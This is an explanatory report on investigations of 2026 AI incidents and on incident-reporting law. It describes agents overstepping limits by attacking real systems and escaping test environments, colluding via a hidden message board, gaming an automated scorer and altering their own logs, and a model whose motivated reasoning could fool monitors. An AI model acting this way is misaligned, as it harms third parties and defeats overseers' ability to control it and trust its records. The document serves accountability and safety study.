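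The institute promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor in real time, and review how it designs its tests. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) addressed each promise in turn, reported that the institute had made all three changes, and described the work that remained. Of the organisations discussed here, the institute was the only one found to have publicly accounted for its promises in this way. However, it assessed its own progress, and it published that assessment in the same week that it became able to resume most of its testing.

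The institute also turned the incident into a test for other models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, staff checked whether it would behave similarly in a simulated exercise (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). It did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A test like this may be more useful than a closed action item because staff can repeat it on each new model to see whether the problem has come back.

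### Replaying the incident

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published a second kind of review, on why the model had acted as it did. UK AISI's blog post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a long technical report by six of the institute's researchers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task.

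Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it had good grounds for this, the fault lay mostly with a confusing test. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed part of the incident:

1. They took the transcript to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code, and produced the kind of summary that an agent uses to keep track of a long task.
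2. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet connection was real.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A second AI model invented realistic responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether the maintainer was real and whether an attack would do harm.

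They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, for each of ten models. Comparing the levels shows whether a particular piece of information changed what a model did, which nobody could learn by reading the original transcript. Weather reviewers cannot rerun an event with people this way. The Joplin team could ask residents why they had ignored the first siren, but could not test whether a clearer siren would have changed their response.

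After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it usually complied, but it still went ahead in three of 25 runs, and 12% is a high failure rate for a direct prohibition.

This makes an honest misunderstanding a poor explanation. The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were also weak. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which are common among real programmers, and sometimes the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had simply been bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have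 supported the opposite conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to test this.

The finding matters for future reviews because investigators and automated monitors both rely on a model's written reasoning. After an earlier incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. A transcript is a less neutral record than an archived radar image because it may include reasoning that makes the model's behaviour look justified.

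### The limits of a replay

A replay's starting point may affect its result. The institute started its replay when the model was already about to attack. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. A replay starting in the first hour of the exercise might therefore make the same clarifications look more effective.

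The gap between what models answered and what they did also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. The gap was clear in only three models, all made by Anthropic, when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, the model in the incident, showed a clear gap with both questions, so the evidence about it is stronger than the evidence about models in general.

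Another limit is that a model may detect the simulation, which is why the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results. The grading was also somewhat circular. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to classify the models' behaviour, and Opus 5 was one of the models under test. This may not have distorted the results, which were unflattering to Anthropic, but checks by another developer's model would make them easier to trust.

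The researchers also tested eight models on 100 different simulated exercises to see whether the July incident was an isolated event. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did. When Mythos 5 didn't try, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do, so it might attack in more than 60% of runs if attacking were easier.

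Newer Anthropic models did far better, with Mythos 5.1 attempting delivery in only 0.3% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The institute's cautious reading is the better one until somebody tests the newer models in a setting they do not recognise as a test.

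### Two reviewers with something at stake

Neither organisation was a neutral judge of the July incident, because the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic would look better if its training had already solved the problem, and focusing on the model's reasoning tends to draw attention away from the institute's missing safeguards. The institute partly addressed this concern by publishing its own errors in August, before it turned to the model.

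Having two reviews still helped, because the institute's doubts give readers reason to question the improvement in newer models. But the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement about Mythos 5 is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams would be.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also expose gaps in a company's own review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and analyses incidents, when they found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the mistake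 and describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and it assessed the institute's transcripts as it had promised in that September review. But it had missed the fourth incident when it was the only one checking. The institute is now sharing its own transcripts of the July test with METR for an independent review.

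## What happened when outsiders investigated an AI incident at OpenAI?

METR had already examined a more serious incident from inside an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Eight days later, it agreed to let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' behavior.

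Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe their work as independent in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But under the definitions used here it was an outside investigation, because they needed OpenAI's consent to see the evidence and to publish anything not already public.

### Seven questions

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

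1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The day before, METR had published questions similar to the first six. OpenAI asked for the seventh and had an interest in the answer, because a faulty test would take some of the blame off its model. But the question was fair, because some of the test's tasks may be impossible. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into software through one particular weakness, and its creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. An agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat.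 The charter for the 2016 blizzard review likewise covered both the guidelines for measuring snow and the observers.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the agreement did not cover checking the start date.

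### How the evidence grew

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They arrived on the evening of 29 July and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the improvised message board the agents had used. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files, so the full set amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files.

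The outside investigators' first draft, on 1 August, drew no confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the material together or how much was missing. Two days later, they proposed a much broader set of data. They also offered to continue without it if they could state the gaps plainly, and OpenAI accepted because assembling more data would take time.

On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators estimated how much was missing from the transcripts they had. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have been traceable to one of them. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI later traced six of them, and its own larger sample suggested that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had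 been trying to explain the attack from that portion, which was unlikely to be typical because OpenAI had selected it by searching for signs of the intrusion.

OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time using a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the board. With the earlier transcripts, the investigators now had about 1,300. They repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They concluded that agents in the new set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's messages, although parts of many transcripts were still missing.

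The investigators had planned to stop after two days, but a third visit changed the report considerably and made its answers on concealment and collaboration much stronger. Until then, they had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, meant a stage of some project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments. They also found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, which an earlier search for deception had missed. The alterations they found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

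Even with three visits, Wijk and colleagues published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The National Weather Service allows 180 days for its assessments.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes), so three people could not have read them all. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI eventually let them use at up to ten times the original rate. But Sol was one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents.

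The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of what they wrote was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of those agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding label, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol had deliberately misled them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

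Relying on Sol was a more serious problem than the UK institute's use of Claude Opus 5 as a grader, because the investigators used Sol to decide what to read. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might well have refused to give a competitor's model access to its transcripts.

The broad findings probably hold despite these errors. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and nearly all of them joined in anyway. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. A few missed cases would not change the overall pattern. Exact figures, such as the 700 attackers, are less reliable.

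### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement left out several subjects:

- How well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- How the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
- Whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- How well OpenAI investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work

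These limits stopped the investigators from following up some of their leads. Agents on the message board often carried out requests from other agents, and one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. That training could explain much of this behavior, but the investigators could not look into it.

The investigators also could not run the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out the kind of replay the UK institute later did with Mythos 5. The investigators could see that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds, but could not test whether a direct order to stop would have made any difference.

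The investigators spoke in some depth to nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. A weather service team would also have asked managers why nobody stopped the tests sooner, but the agreement did not allow the investigators to ask that.

### OpenAI's power over the text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text.

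The private version of the report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details are a more serious loss to readers, because the training may well have caused the behaviour.

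OpenAI sent feedback or redactions on four occasions. In response, the investigators corrected mistakes and also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Wijk and colleagues may have been able to refuse such edits, as the leader of a weather service assessment can, but they say in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main claims and conclusions.

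This admission is unusually honest, and it makes the report's facts easier to trust than its emphasis. Readers cannot tell which judgment calls the investigators had in mind, or how the report would have read without them. METR refused a fee, unlike the lawyers who investigated Cruise and depended on their client for payment. But METR still depends on AI companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can turn away the next team.

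### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day. The report drew partly on the outsiders' work, but they did not see it in advance and had agreed not to verify it.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards | April to late July, including earlier training |
| Main subject | What the agents did, and why | The attack, OpenAI's response and the behaviour's origins in training |
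| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine interviews | System records, training and test runs, and advice from outside specialists |
| Remedies | Outside the agreement | Changes to security, monitoring, training and incident response |

According to OpenAI's wider account, its staff had several warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of that service. They took it offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events leading to the attack began.

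OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though staff had identified it in June. The report does not explain why the information did not reach them, or what the on-call staff knew when they let the test continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The outsiders could not pursue these questions, and OpenAI has only partly answered them.

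OpenAI had better evidence about training than the outsiders did. It reviewed millions of model runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the main model. In some cases, the training system had rewarded a model for using a forbidden method to get around an obstacle. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased. It is plausible that the behaviour came from training, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this.

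The reports are hard to reconcile on two points. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already recognized that their tasks were impossible and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their analysis of 100 agents, this was classed as the primary motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the primary motive for about 30%. These percentages are rough because an AI model did the classifying and the two motives overlap. Even so, better protection for the answers would not have removed the more common motive.

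The other discrepancy is about tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but the outsiders found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different runs or different logs, but neither report addresses the other's finding, so readers can't tell whether they do.

As one of its remedies, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect signs of serious misbehaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule reverses the default of 27 June, when the test kept running, and an auditor could check whether staff follow it. OpenAI also reports that its present monitoring would have summoned its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is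 encouraging, but the company expanded the monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like. Many of the other remedies are still under development, and the plan gives no completion dates.

### METR's own standard

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR set out what a proper investigation would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

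METR wants investigators to establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other conditions. It then wants them to trace the behaviour to its causes, if possible to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's remedies would deal with those causes. The access it asked for was much wider than what OpenAI granted:

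| METR's standard | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The main model was unavailable |
| See complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreement |
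| For the most thorough work, remove parts of the training data and study the effect | Outside the agreement |

In six days at OpenAI, the investigators answered most of METR's questions about what the agents did but almost none about why they were disposed to do it. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. This was a good investigation of the narrower kind.

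### Was it worth doing on these terms?

Even someone who admires the investigators' work could object to the arrangement. OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the evidence and could cut the text, yet it could tell the public that outsiders had examined the incident. It gained much of the credibility of an independent inquiry without exposing its managers to one. The National Transportation Safety Board does not have to negotiate such terms with airlines, and AI investigators would need a law to give them similar powers.

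Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement by citing the access they got. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they found gaps. It could instead have published after the first visit with a note about missing data. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

The public knows more because outsiders investigated. Otherwise, it would have only OpenAI's simpler explanation of the agents' motives and its assurance about tampering. But the investigation set a precedent only for examining what an AI system did. The public still has to take OpenAI's word for what the company knew beforehand and why it carried on testing.

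### METR's work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR's investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The agreement ran for eight weeks, but the two sides could extend it, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees could share confidential information with its investigators.

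Anthropic had also revised its own explanation, which was a good reason to want a second opinion. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It still could not identify a single root cause in training, and it had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

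A limited search found no METR report on these incidents published by early December, so the outcome is unclear. Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but the two sides may have extended the agreement, or METR may still be writing its report.

METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that autumn, and both show some of the terms available to outsiders. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on one internal document. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had begun before Anthropic announced its new approach to outside evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

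The second was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They had far more time than the team at OpenAI, but readers saw less of what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

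METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Research methods are probably more commercially sensitive than the record of a security failure, so a report on the four incidents might have to omit less. But Anthropic's promise covers what METR may see, and readers will also need to know how much of that METR may publish.

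## Who can require an AI incident to be investigated?

METR could examine the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because both companies agreed. A law could remove the need for consent, but it would have to do more than most AI laws do now. These laws mainly create a duty to report that an incident happened, which a company can meet by sending an official a paragraph to read and file. A duty to investigate would require somebody to establish why the incident happened, and a duty to publish would require the findings to be made public.

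### What developers must report

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires anyone to find out what caused an AI incident. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, a short description and the reason it qualifies. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but from 2027 the office will produce an annual summary without naming companies. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

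Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to investigate serious incidents. They will also have to report each incident to a national authority, assess the risk and correct the fault. They may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry until they have told the authorities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

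Article 55, which already applies, covers the largest general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports and asks for a root cause analysis. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Duty to investigate | Duty to publish the findings |
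|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | None |
| EU, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider | None |
| EU, Article 55 and the code of practice | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, under the code | None |

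Even in the EU, then, the company investigates itself unless a regulator decides to step in, and the public may never see the result.

All except Article 73 also put the duty on developers, who may not be the first to hear of a problem. A hospital that uses an AI transcription tool will probably hear about invented text long before the model's developer does. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites these figures to argue that both developers and the companies offering AI services should have a channel for users' reports.

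### Why the July incident may not have counted

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell any American state when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls the law unclear and concludes that OpenAI "arguably" had no such duty. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The July attack hurt nobody and caused little financial loss.

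The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The incident must meet three further tests:

- **Deception.** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July the public record did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Not provoked by a test.** Nobody had designed OpenAI's hacking test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident probably meets this condition.
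- **A materially higher risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses is a long way from mass casualties.

They object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until somebody has investigated it, even though a report is meant to prompt that investigation. Events later that summer supported this objection. In late August, METR and Redwood's investigators reported that some agents had altered records of their own actions, which strengthens the case that deception took place. But the investigators learned this during a voluntary inquiry, weeks after a 15-day deadline would have passed. A developer that never looked for altered records would have had less reason to think it had to file a report.

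Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what governments know about the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failed safeguards. They accept that this would produce more reports, so they suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency. They also want the agency that receives the reports to have the power to investigate, because officials will not know which details they need until something has gone wrong.

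### Regulators that can already demand evidence

The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The companies may have a defence because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That defence looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public when it took part in the attack.

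The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission can compel documents and testimony, but it is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Its lawyers may establish whether a company misled its customers without needing to determine why an agent attacked a third party's server.

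Several state attorneys general have also shown interest in the July incident. But Arnold and Llerena argued in *The Guardian* in September that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. That still seems right for the United States, where the agencies with subpoena power mainly investigate whether laws were broken. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office comes closer to having both, but it isn't publicly known to have finished an investigation of this kind.

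### The National Transportation Safety Board

In the United States, the NTSB's expert investigators can examine one kind of AI failure, crashes of automated vehicles. On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The driver who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone.

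An NTSB investigation differs from METR's work at OpenAI in four main ways.

**Subpoenas.** The board can order people to testify and hand over records, and can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

Under the party system, the board invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, including the manufacturer, to help gather facts under its direction. Their lawyers and insurers may not take part. Parties can propose conclusions, but they do not write the analysis, and they must let the board decide when to release investigative information. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to another investigation because the company had published its own account of a fatal crash. OpenAI, by contrast, published its report on the same day the outsiders published theirs.

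The board's members vote on a formal statement of why the accident happened. After Herzberg's death, they named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. They also criticised Arizona's oversight. These wider findings matter more to other companies than the probable cause, which on its own would lead a reader to blame one distracted employee.

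The board publishes much of the evidence in a public docket, including factual reports and interview transcripts. An engineer at a rival company can use it to check the board's reasoning, whereas readers of METR's report had to rely on 30 quotations that OpenAI had approved.

The board can't fine anyone or order a recall. It makes recommendations, and the US transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. Wei and Heim think this lack of regulatory power helps, because companies cooperate more readily with an agency that cannot punish them. The law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

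In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation into Waymo after the company's robotaxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Nobody had been injured. Waymo had already recalled its software to fix the problem, but the school district reported that the cars were still passing stopped buses. The NTSB can therefore investigate a near miss and examine why the company's own fix failed. Its investigations usually take one to two years, so it may not publish a probable cause until 2027 or later.

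Whether an AI failure gets this kind of investigation depends on where it happens. The NTSB can investigate a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, but it has no authority over an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The nearest precedent for software is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under a presidential order. Its part-time members came from private companies and from federal agencies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on cooperation.

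The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and reached the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation for the theft of a vital digital key without evidence to support it, and had left the statement uncorrected for months, amending it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. In May 2024, Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

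The board's review of Microsoft is good evidence that outsiders can investigate a software company without a subpoena and still reach unwelcome conclusions. But Microsoft sells a lot to the government, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. The board never learned how the hackers obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know. The board also never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, an earlier attack on federal agencies, although the presidential order had named it as the board's first subject. A body that chooses its cases with the government's approval can avoid those that might embarrass the government.

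The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to make the Cyber Safety Review Board permanent and give it limited subpoena powers, but Congress did not do so. In January 2025, the new administration used a departmental memo to dismiss the members of all the department's advisory committees. This ended the board before it could finish its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The NTSB has survived changes of government since the 1960s because a statute establishes it and defines its duties and powers.

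### What other industries learned about reporting

An investigator also has to hear about incidents, and companies may not report them if they expect to be fined or otherwise punished. Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single reporting system rarely works both for punishing companies and for learning from their mistakes. An industry may therefore need separate systems for the two purposes.

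Mandatory reporting works best for severe and clearly defined harm. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies can also dispute whether a vague rule applies. When American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects, some denied that a problem was related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the same problem. An AI developer could just as easily dispute what counts as "deceptive techniques".

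Mandates tend to miss events that did no harm, which are far more common than those that did. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Industries usually collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems, and aviation's is the most admired. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it.

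When the railways copied this system, with NASA again running it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing than railways, since AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Aviation also runs some of its programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in AI.

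Fear of reprisal is a main reason that individuals don't report, and anonymity doesn't remove that fear for everyone. Anonymity also makes it harder to hold a company to account, because investigators cannot ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. Most systems that oblige companies to report therefore record who is reporting, even if they keep it confidential. For AI, this suggests requiring named companies to report serious incidents and giving employees a separate, protected channel for reporting near misses. But the evidence comes from industries with more settled technology, and Wei and Heim do not claim to know which design would suit AI.

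### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Developers of frontier models would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

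The bill would cover more incidents than the state laws because "loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody was harmed. The July incident would probably qualify, since the agents escaped their test environment. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent that exceeded its instructions for an hour was never out of control.

The under secretary would have to review every developer's report, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no power to summon witnesses or demand documents to investigate one. The reports would stay confidential, and Congress and the president would receive only anonymised totals each year. This secrecy fits poorly with the case one sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, made for the bill. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, she called the July escape "exactly the kind of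 incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The bill comes closer to requiring an investigation in its rules for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety at least every six months. The assessors could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and would have to describe any limits on their access. They would send their report to the government and the company at the same time. These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI. But the assessors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, and would not have to reconstruct a particular incident. The company would also choose and pay them, subject to federal rules on conflicts of interest.

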